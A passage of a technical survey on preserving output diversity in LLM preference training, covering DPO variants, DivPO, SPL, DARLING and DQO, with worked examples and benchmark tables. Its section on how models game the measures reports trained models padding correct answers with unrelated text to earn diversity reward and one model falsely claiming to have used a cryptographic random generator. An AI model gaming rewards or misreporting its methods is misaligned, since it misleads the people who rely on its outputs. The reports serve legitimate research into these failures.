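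## How can preference losses such as DPO keep outputs varied?

DPO has no separate reward to redesign, so researchers who want varied outputs change either the pairs it trains on or the loss. Both approaches have increased variety with a modest loss of quality, though mostly in creative writing and chat, and with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most of these methods still let DPO widen the gap between the two responses in a pair without limit, which is one cause of the lost variety.

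### How DPO narrows outputs

DPO aims at the same optimum as reward maximisation with a KL penalty. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write that optimum without any reward. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

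At the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 10. Suppose the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and 80% of raters prefer the first. The optimal policy then makes the first response $4^{10}$, or about a million, times likelier than the second. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this example to argue that DPO turns a majority view into almost the only view. Even a 55% preference, which might reflect a choice between two synonyms, becomes a probability of 88%.

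The data make this worse, because preference datasets often hold a single judgment for each pair. DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has grown since training began. This loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so it has no minimum. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal probability of the rejected response is then zero, however strong the KL penalty. If four out of five recorded judgments had favoured the preferred response, the loss would have a minimum at $m = \log 4$, or 1.39. Even with three raters per pair, though, a response that 80% of people prefer wins unanimously 51% of the time. If raters lean towards familiar text, as the work on typicality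 bias suggests, many of these one-sided pairs push the model towards conventional responses.

In practice, training stops long before any probability reaches zero. Azar and colleagues suggest that the older two-stage method, which trains a reward model and then optimizes the language model against it, is less affected because its reward model never fits the infinite reward gaps implied by pairs with unanimous preferences.

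Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) helps keep outputs varied by replacing DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which pulls the log-ratio towards a fixed target. The table shows the optimal probability ratio between two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with a penalty weight of 0.1 for both DPO and IPO.

| Raters who prefer the first response | Ratio under DPO | Ratio under IPO |
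|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 100% | No limit | 148 |

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small problems with a handful of actions. On real models, IPO doesn't seem to reduce quality much compared with DPO. Kim and colleagues report a comparison for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which IPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 46.8% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and DPO had 48.2%, but that comparison didn't measure variety.

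### Choosing different pairs

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. For each prompt, it samples a pool of responses and scores them with a reward model. It counts a response as good if its reward is within $\rho$ percent of the pool's reward range from the highest reward, and as poor if it is within the same distance of the lowest. It then uses the most unusual good response as the preferred one and the most ordinary poor response as the rejected one.

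Suppose a prompt asks for a one-line story about a lighthouse, and the pool contains six responses:

| | Story | Reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The keeper guides a lost ship home | 0.90 | −20 |
| B | The keeper writes to his dead wife | 0.85 | −24 |
| C | The gulls elect the lamp as their king | 0.80 | −38 |
| D | The keeper finds a message in a bottle | 0.50 | −22 |
| E | A storm arrives and then it stops | 0.30 | −18 |
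| F | Disconnected words | 0.20 | −60 |

The rewards span 0.70, so $\rho = 20\%$ gives a band of 0.14 at each end. A, B and C are good, E and F are poor, and D is neither. DPO would usually pair the best response with the worst, preferring A to F, which makes an already common story more likely. DivPO prefers C to E. With $\rho = 0$, DivPO would choose the same pair as DPO, so $\rho$ controls how much quality DivPO trades for variety.

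DivPO's pair doesn't discourage F, the gibberish. Lanchantin and colleagues had a similar problem in their first experiment, so they added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to stop quality from falling.

In that experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Every valid persona earned the same reward, so DivPO favored rare personas over common ones. The table shows the number of different names, cities and occupations, each divided by the number of valid outputs and then averaged. "Fresh samples" means the model generated new responses throughout training.

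| Model | Different attributes | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO, fresh samples | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, fresh samples | 54.1% | 99.8% |

DPO's outputs become even less varied when it trains on fresh samples, because each round's samples come from a model that has already lost variety. DivPO's share of different names is more than six times as high as DPO's. The "45.6%" in the abstract is the difference in percentage points. The original model's figure isn't comparable with the others, because it had fewer than half as many valid outputs and the share of different names tends to fall as the sample grows. The task also consists of one prompt, used for both training and testing, and the DivPO runs in this table chose pairs by how often each attribute occurred, which is close to what the test measures.

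The second experiment is a better test of generalisation. Models were given a title and listed five words for a story with that title. They were trained on 5,000 titles and tested on 1,000 others. At $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 11 included "witness". DivPO's lists contained 58 different words at the same average reward. Choosing pairs by the model's own probabilities worked best, raising the number of different words by 35.1% over the original model, compared with 15.7% for word frequency and 2% for a language model asked to judge diversity.

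The abstract describes the 74.6% as an increase in "story diversity", but it was measured on the word lists. When the original Llama model turned the lists into full paragraphs, those from DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's lists and 6% more than those from the original model's own lists.

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) compares sets of responses instead of single ones, which makes sense in principle because variety is a property of a set. Its multi-sample version of DPO did better than ordinary DPO at writing fiction.

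### Changing the divergence

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, made an early attempt to change the loss itself. Their method, f-DPO, derives a DPO-style loss for other divergences from the reference model. If $u$ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\big)$$

where the function $f$ defines the divergence, and $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected responses. The reverse KL has $f'(u) = \log u + 1$, which gives DPO. The forward KL has $f'(u) = -1/u$, so the margin is $\beta(1/u_l - 1/u_w)$.

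With the forward KL, the policy can change much less and still reach a given margin. To reach a margin of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO has to increase the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of 22,000. Under the forward KL, it is enough for the rejected response to fall to an eleventh of its reference probability. In the 80% example, the less popular response keeps a probability of 3.5% under the forward KL, compared with about one in a million under DPO.

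The forward KL makes outputs more varied, but the policy learns less from the preferences. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. With the reverse KL, the model reached an alignment accuracy of 67.2% and a distinct 2-gram share of 0.151. With the forward KL, the share rose to 0.210 but accuracy fell to 54.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gave results close to those of the reverse KL on both measures.

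Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), which trains the policy so that its odds on each pair, measured relative to the reference model, match the raters' odds. Bregman divergences, a family of measures of mismatch, provide many losses for this, including DPO's. Kim and colleagues prove that all these losses have the same optimum if the model is flexible enough. BPO therefore leaves the million-to-one ratio in the 80% example unchanged and affects only how training approaches it, by weighting some pairs more than others.

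They compared the losses on the same dialogue data, again with Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against the ones raters had preferred. The table includes f-PO, an earlier method that also keeps DPO's target but measures the distance to it differently.

| Loss | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 33.5% | 3.508 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.801 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 3.354 |
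| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5% | 2.369 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5% | 2.531 |
| BPO, best version | 57.0% | 3.010 |

The forward KL kept most of the entropy, but its win rate was barely above that of the model before preference training. The best version of BPO had a higher win rate than DPO and lost about 30% less entropy. The win rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test prompts, so the 8.5-point gap between BPO and DPO could be due to chance. A second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, is more convincing. BPO won 61.0% of comparisons and DPO won 47.0%, and BPO again had higher entropy.

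It is unclear why BPO preserves entropy. Its best version has a setting $\lambda$ that controls how hard it pushes on pairs the policy already ranks correctly. As a pair's margin grows from 0 to 3, the strength of DPO's push falls from 0.5 to 0.05, while BPO's rises from 0.5 to 1.1 with $\lambda = 0.5$. For a pair with one recorded judgment, this should widen the margin even faster than DPO does, and for any positive $\lambda$ the loss has no lower limit. Kim and colleagues link the improvement to a wider spread of margins, but that doesn't explain why the outputs became more varied. BPO also raised win rates on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but they didn't report how varied those models' outputs were.

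### Separating entropy from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It equals the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's responses, minus the policy's own entropy. A single coefficient $\beta$ therefore sets both how closely the policy follows the reference model and how strongly training rewards entropy. Their method, soft preference learning (SPL), gives entropy its own weight $\alpha$:

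$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\alpha\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}}$$

By the same argument as for the KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to the denominator:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

This is the optimum given earlier for a KL penalty plus an entropy bonus, here with a bonus of $\alpha - \beta$. SPL can aim at it without reinforcement learning, through a small change to DPO's loss:

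$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

In the 80% example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the ratio from about a million to 16. At $\alpha = 1$ it is 4, which exactly matches the raters' 4-to-1 split. Whether an exact match is good depends on why raters disagree. In the dialogue data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and much of that may be error rather than a difference in values. SPL also can't help when raters are unanimous about a pair, because the optimal ratio is then infinite at every $\alpha$.

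Other methods model disagreement among people directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that first trains the model to predict how beliefs are distributed among people, then trains it to write a response that fits a given belief.

SPL's optimum is also the DPO optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. This is equivalent to sampling from the DPO policy at temperature $\alpha/\beta$, with the temperature applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. Slocum and colleagues stress that whole-response temperature preserves the ranking of responses by probability, while token temperature may change it.

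Suppose a response can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.6 and leads to one of two equally likely good endings. The second has a probability of 0.4. It leads to one good ending 80% of the time and to each of 20 poor endings 1% of the time.

| | Likeliest response | Each of the other two good ones | All 20 poor ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
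| Token temperature 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Whole-response temperature 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

Token temperature makes the most likely response much less likely than the other two, while whole-response temperature keeps it slightly ahead. But the poor responses gain even more total probability under whole-response temperature, because there are so many of them. Preserving the order of responses by probability is therefore not enough to preserve quality. SPL's good results probably depend on training that never reaches the optimum and uses real responses, few of which are gibberish.

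Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on dialogue, sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, and plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with token temperature in all nine combinations. In six of the nine, it beat every sampling method they tried, including those that filter out unlikely tokens. Its output quality also fell at high settings, but the text never became mostly nonsense.

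The mathematics tests used 200 problems from each of two datasets, with up to 128 samples per problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts, and 4% more than DPO sampled at a higher temperature. The hardest problems are only part of the 200-problem sample, so these gains may amount to very few problems. SPL also made the model less overconfident on multiple-choice questions without reducing its accuracy.

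### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply DPO's loss on each pair by the *deviation* of the preferred response, meaning its average embedding distance from the other responses to the same prompt. They first rescale the deviations so that the smallest is 0 and the average is 1. If this is done by subtracting the smallest deviation from each and dividing by the average of the results, deviations of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3.

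The data came from a Reddit forum where several people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. Stories from the best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, varied in meaning almost as much as the human stories, and their reward was close to that of the best commercial models tested.

Five of the researchers then compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's sets more diverse than GPT-4o's every time. Against ordinary DPO, they chose the new model in 62% of cases and DPO in 26%. But they barely agreed with one another on the DPO comparison (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the difference may be hard for readers to notice.

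Quality fell when each prompt had at most four responses, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) extends the aim of keeping outputs varied to agents, which act in a series of steps. It argues that earlier methods work only on whole responses or pairs. Its training data group alternative continuations from the same state and label each by its outcome, so that the policy can retain several successful ones. The paper also describes versions of DPO that let two similarly good responses tie. Ties address one-sided pairs more directly than most methods here, since they don't force an arbitrary winner.

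### Costs and side effects

| Method | Needs beyond ordinary pairs | Fresh samples | Cost to quality in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | A reward model and a pool of responses per prompt | At least once | Reward 6.4% below DPO's on word lists |
| f-DPO, forward KL | Nothing | No | Nearly all of DPO's gain in win rate |
| BPO | Nothing | No | None found |
| SPL | Nothing | No | Worse than DPO on easier mathematics |
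| Deviation weights | Three or more responses per prompt and an embedding model | No | Lower reward with few responses per prompt |

DivPO takes the most compute. For the word lists, it sampled and scored 100 responses per training prompt to get one preference pair. But it can use any prompt, while deviation weights need a dataset that already has several responses to each prompt. When Chung and colleagues compared the two on their Reddit stories, deviation weights gave more variety and DivPO usually had a slightly higher reward. However, DivPO had to choose from existing human stories in that test instead of the model's own samples, so the results may understate what it can do.

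*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are already more varied than the data they should match. A loss that always rewards unusual responses would increase this mismatch.

The measures of variety may also be too shallow. In 2026, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still collapsed under training methods meant to preserve diversity. Two stories can use different words and have distant embeddings while following the same arc, so DivPO and deviation weights could reward both as unusual. Deviation weights work with any measure of distance, so researchers could add emotional arcs to the weights and check whether the arcs then stay varied.

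## How can variety and quality be rewarded together without a verifier?

No program can check whether a story is good or advice is sound, so a reward for these tasks has to combine fallible judgments of how good a response is and how much it differs from the others. Such rewards can prevent most of the loss of variety caused by training on quality alone, and some of the trained models also write better by automated measures. However, human readers have tested only a few of these methods, in small studies, and models have learned to get higher scores for difference by padding their responses.

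### Why difference needs a quality condition

If training rewarded only difference, the best policy would write nonsense, because random strings differ from each other more than good stories do. A smaller diversity bonus added to a quality reward can still draw the policy away from quality. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that on a hard mathematics problem, a different answer is much easier to write than a correct one. Its remedies include capping the diversity reward and giving it only for correct answers. For open-ended tasks, a reward model's score has to replace correctness.

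### DARLING

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), developed at Meta. DARLING samples eight responses per prompt and uses a classifier to decide whether each pair of responses means the same thing. The classifier is a small language model trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. It agreed with human labels on 78% of 100 other pairs, more often than GPT-4o did.

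The classifier's decisions sort the rollouts into groups with the same meaning. If $m_i$ of the $n$ rollouts share the meaning of rollout $i$, counting itself, its diversity score and its final reward are

$$d_i = \frac{n-m_i}{n-1}, \qquad \tilde r_i = r_i\,d_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward model's score. Suppose two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two share nothing with them or with each other. The "bug" jokes each have a diversity of 2/3, and the others have 1. If all four jokes were the same, every reward would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

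To avoid magnifying small reward gaps, DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### Multiply, add or set a threshold?

Suppose a prompt asks for a poem about the sea. Six of eight rollouts share one excellent idea, one has a good but unusual idea, and one is unusual and bad. The last three columns show each poem's advantage, without the division, under three ways of combining the scores. The third gives a poem credit for diversity only if its quality is at least 0.5.

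| Poem | Quality | Diversity | Multiply | Add | Add above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, common (six) | 0.90 | 0.29 | −0.05 | −0.07 | +0.06 |
| Good, rare | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.39 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| Bad, rare | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.93 |

Adding the quality and variety scores discourages the excellent poems slightly more than the bad one. Multiplying them puts the poems in the right order, but only just, since the bad poem would have ranked above the excellent ones if its quality score had been 0.3.

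Multiplying quality by diversity doesn't remove the problem when a prompt has only one good answer. Suppose the right answer has a quality of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, and the policy gives the right one with probability $p$. Their average diversities are then $1-p$ and $p$. With large groups and no KL penalty, training settles where both answers earn the same reward, $0.9(1-p) = 0.2p$, so the policy gives the wrong answer 18% of the time. Adding the scores instead gives 15%. With groups of eight, multiplying gives about 8%, because a rare rollout also raises the diversity of the other seven, which raises the average its own reward is compared with. A quality threshold of 0.5 would eliminate the wrong answer.

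Li and colleagues chose multiplication because it needs no weight to balance two scores on different scales, and *GARDO* (2025) gives the same reason for multiplying in image generation. When Li and colleagues compared the two methods, adding did about as well as multiplying once they had standardised both scores. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, multiplying had a win rate of 55.2% and adding 53.2%. On creative prompts from ArenaHard, the rates were 68.8% and 69.2%.

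Multiplying quality by diversity also requires positive quality scores. If two equally good responses score −2, and the common one has a diversity of 0.29 while the rare one has a diversity of 1, their rewards become −0.57 and −2, so the policy learns to avoid rare responses.

### Results on open-ended tasks

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot logs. They compared DARLING with GRPO, the unlikeliness reward and, for the smaller model, DivPO, which builds preference pairs from unusual good responses. GPT-4o judged responses on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which are scored by win rate against a fixed model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged responses on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test scored by Elo rating. NoveltyBench measures the number of distinct responses.

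| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard 2.0, creative | ArenaHard 1.0 | EQ-Bench | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 31.9% | 7.1% | 30.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 45.5% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 39.7% | 639 | 4.34 |
| 8B, unlikeliness | 45.6% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 724 | 3.53 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, original | 44.6% | 17.7% | 64.9% | 737 | 2.95 |
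| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 79.2% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, unlikeliness | 69.5% | 84.2% | 76.4% | 1346 | 3.15 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 85.7% | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING has the best score in every column. For the 8B model, though, it mostly preserved existing variety, while GRPO removed more than half of it.

Much of DARLING's quality gain on two of the benchmarks came from no longer dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO without that division won 52.6% on AlpacaEval and 68.1% on ArenaHard's creative prompts, only 2.6 and 0.7 points behind DARLING. This change does not account for the diversity gain, because GRPO without the division still produced only 2.28 distinct responses. However, no human readers compared the outputs, and NoveltyBench favors DARLING because its scoring classifier was trained on the same human labels as DARLING's own.

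Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING and found almost no increase in variety. The trained model produced 20.5 distinct responses out of 64 per prompt, compared with 18.1 for the original model, a difference within the margin of error. Quality, as scored by another language model, rose from 90.5 to 93.6 out of 100.

They compared DARLING with the original model, not with a model trained on quality alone, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. Their setup may also have affected the result. Their description of GRPO includes the division by the standard deviation, and in the original study, restoring that division cut DARLING's distinct responses from 5.49 to 3.35. They also used a different reward model, and any negative scores from it would have turned the diversity reward into a penalty.

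### Did variety improve the writing?

Li and colleagues attribute the higher quality to exploration. Training on quality alone soon makes a policy's rollouts too similar to learn much from. A policy that continues to sample varied responses has more chances to find a better one, which training can then reinforce.

Their mathematics experiments test this idea more cleanly, because a verifier scores the answers and dropping the standard deviation made almost no difference. They trained a second classifier on labels from Llama-3.3-70B to decide whether two solutions use the same strategy. It matched 89% of the labels on held-out pairs, but this is only weak evidence that mathematicians would agree with it. The scores below are averages over four competition benchmarks.

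| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | GRPO | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | DARLING | 36.1% | 70.2% |

The paper's text puts the 14B model's pass@1 gain at 1.9 points, but its scores for the individual benchmarks average to a gain of 3.9. The largest gains in pass@128 came on HMMT, the hardest of the four benchmarks, which fits the exploration account. But three of them have only 30 problems each, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

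### Scoring a whole set with a determinant

DARLING compares responses in pairs. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which scores the whole set at once. DQO embeds each of $k$ responses as a unit vector and puts the vectors' dot products in a matrix $L$. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two responses with similarity $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$, which is 1 if the responses are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

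The determinant detects repetition that an average distance can miss. Four responses made up of two copies each of two unrelated ideas have an average distance of 2/3. Four different ideas with a similarity of 1/3 between every pair have the same average distance, but their determinant is 0.59, while that of the duplicated set is 0.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so DQO adds the identity matrix $I$ before taking logarithms. Each response then earns its reward-model score plus

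$$\alpha\,\log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

where $L_{-i}$ leaves out response $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity. With four responses and $\alpha = 1$, this bonus is 0.69 for each if they are all unrelated and 0.22 if they are all identical.

Chen and colleagues asked each trained model 100 times to recommend a city. The GRPO model chose Tokyo 97 times. A version of DQO that used average distance chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. The determinant version named 11 cities, but chose three of them 86 times in total.

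On general instructions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DQO wrote more varied responses than one trained with PPO (0.69 against 0.64 by distinct 4-grams). Its average reward was also higher (5.92 against 5.65), but another table gives 6.56 for what appears to be the same model, so the quality gain is doubtful. People who compared the two models' responses to 18 prompts also tended to find DQO's more varied, with an average rating of 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means DQO is clearly more varied. The paper describes these ratings as highly correlated with GPT-4o-mini's, but the published scores correlate at only about 0.4.

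IPS-GRPO divides an answer's reward by how often that answer occurs. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) similarly reduces the reward where many outcomes are close together. Its experiments are on prompts for image generators.

### Rewards designed for stories

DIVLM, the method in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026), uses a language model to label each story with one of nine genres, one of three tones and one of three styles. The reward for variety is highest when ten stories for the same prompt spread evenly across the labels, and it also favours names that don't recur in the other stories. A story earns this reward only if it passes at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no comments about itself. The model's labels agreed with human labels 90% of the time, and people agreed with each other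 92% of the time.

Training the model on novels and stories and then applying reinforcement learning raised the average diversity reward from 0.378 to 0.705. Reinforcement learning alone raised it only to 0.447.

Three readers rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts on scales from 1 to 5. The table also shows the stories' embedding distance on the full test set.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Embedding distance |
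|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.135 |
| DPO with deviation weights | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 |
| DIVLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 |

These reader ratings are the best human evidence for any of these rewards, though the readers didn't rate the original model's stories. Deviation weighting ranks first on embedding distance, but readers clearly preferred DIVLM for variety. Fewer than 2% of the deviation-weighted stories reached an ending, far worse than in that method's original study, so the baseline may have been badly set up.

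### Varying the prompt during training

Two other methods also change the prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives each of six rollouts a numbered role, with an instruction such as "You are role 3". The diversity reward is the embedding distance to the nearest of the other five responses, so two copies of an unusual idea both get a diversity reward of zero. A response must first reach a quality threshold based on five responses from the original model to the same prompt. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades and the original named about 18. Without a role, the trained model behaves as it ordinarily would, which is useful for questions with one right answer.

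Albalak and colleagues leave the writing model unchanged and train a second model to write short hints for it. They reward hints that lead to good, varied responses unlike the writing model's usual ones. With a new hint each time, 64 responses contained 45.3 distinct ones on average, and quality fell from 90.5 to 85.7. DARLING with an added reward for departing from the original model's responses reached 28.1 distinct responses at a quality of 88.4. The hint model also worked with writing models it had not been trained with. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct responses rose from 2.8 to 28.5 and quality rose slightly. Language models and classifiers made all the judgments of quality and distinctness. The method also requires generating a hint for every response.

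### How models game the measures

When Chen and colleagues combined DQO with a verifier that checked only the final answer, the model solved the problem and then padded its responses with unrelated text that made them differ. They tried multiplying the diversity bonus by each response's similarity to the prompt, but the model still added padding, such as an invented problem about Bobby's dog after a correct answer about Bobby's lunch breaks. A reward model that scored the entire response prevented this.

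Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they replaced their classifier with a count of unique 4-grams. The model added reflections on how hard the problem was or switched languages, and its pass@1 in mathematics fell slightly below GRPO's.

DARLING's classifier is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, with no explanation, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model named three different shops across four answers, but justified each at length despite the instruction. When asked to pick a number, it chose 53 twice, 67 and 73, and in some answers falsely claimed to have used a cryptographic random number generator. A reward model that gives high scores to confident detail would not penalise that claim.

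**Format and style.** In experiments by Albalak and colleagues, DARLING's responses became long and heavily formatted, while DGRPO, a simpler reward that multiplies quality by average embedding distance, led to very short ones. Both methods' responses drifted further from the original model's use of common function words than responses written with hints did. Rewarding embedding distance can also make stories more alike in style. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos used it in place of their labels, the distance rose, but the score for variety of style fell from 0.546 to 0.237 during reinforcement learning.

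Reward models learn mostly from ordinary responses, so they are probably least reliable on the strange ones that a diversity reward amplifies. In the group of eight poems, multiplication gives a rare poem's quality score 3.5 times the weight of a common one's, so overrating a rare, bizarre poem has 3.5 times the effect of overrating a common one by the same amount. A threshold doesn't help if the mistaken score is above it.

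Larger groups of responses give a better estimate of which responses are rare, but they don't reliably produce better results. Albalak and colleagues trained DGRPO, with the added reward for departing from the original model, on groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64. From size 8 to size 64, quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1 and distinct responses fell from 33.4 to 24.5, while distance from the original model's responses rose steadily. Their combined measures of quality and variety were best at 32.

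## Does more variety cost single-attempt accuracy?

Keeping a model's outputs varied doesn't have to lower its single-attempt accuracy, and some training methods have improved both. But variety and accuracy often conflict late in training, when a model becomes more reliable on problems it can already solve and stops solving others.

### What pass@k depends on

Models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@k. Suppose one model solves every problem on half of its attempts, and another always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first has a pass@8 of 0.996 and the second has a pass@8 of 0.5.

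When samples are independent, pass@k on a single problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the model's success probability on that problem. It depends only on $p$, so it doesn't measure the variety of methods the model uses.

The formula also means that pass@1 and pass@k can't move in opposite directions on the same problem, because both rise with $p$. A trade-off can arise only in an average over several problems. If training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.05 to zero on another, average pass@1 rises from 0.28 to 0.45, but average pass@64 falls from 0.98 to 0.50.

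### When untrained models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier, on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

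They also followed a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 training problems and 821 test problems from the same source:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised test accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised test accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so by then the model was mostly learning those particular problems.

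The trade-off seen within this run doesn't appear when comparing different algorithms. Of the six that Yue and colleagues compared, RLOO and Reinforce++ had the highest test accuracy, at 28.1% and 28.0%. Their pass@256 scores, 69.2% and 69.7%, were also at or near the top and slightly above the base model's. ReMax had the lowest accuracy, 23.8%, and a lower pass@256, 67.5%.

Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k tested. Accuracy and coverage can therefore rise together when the training data includes solutions the model rarely finds by itself.

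### Lucky guesses and longer training

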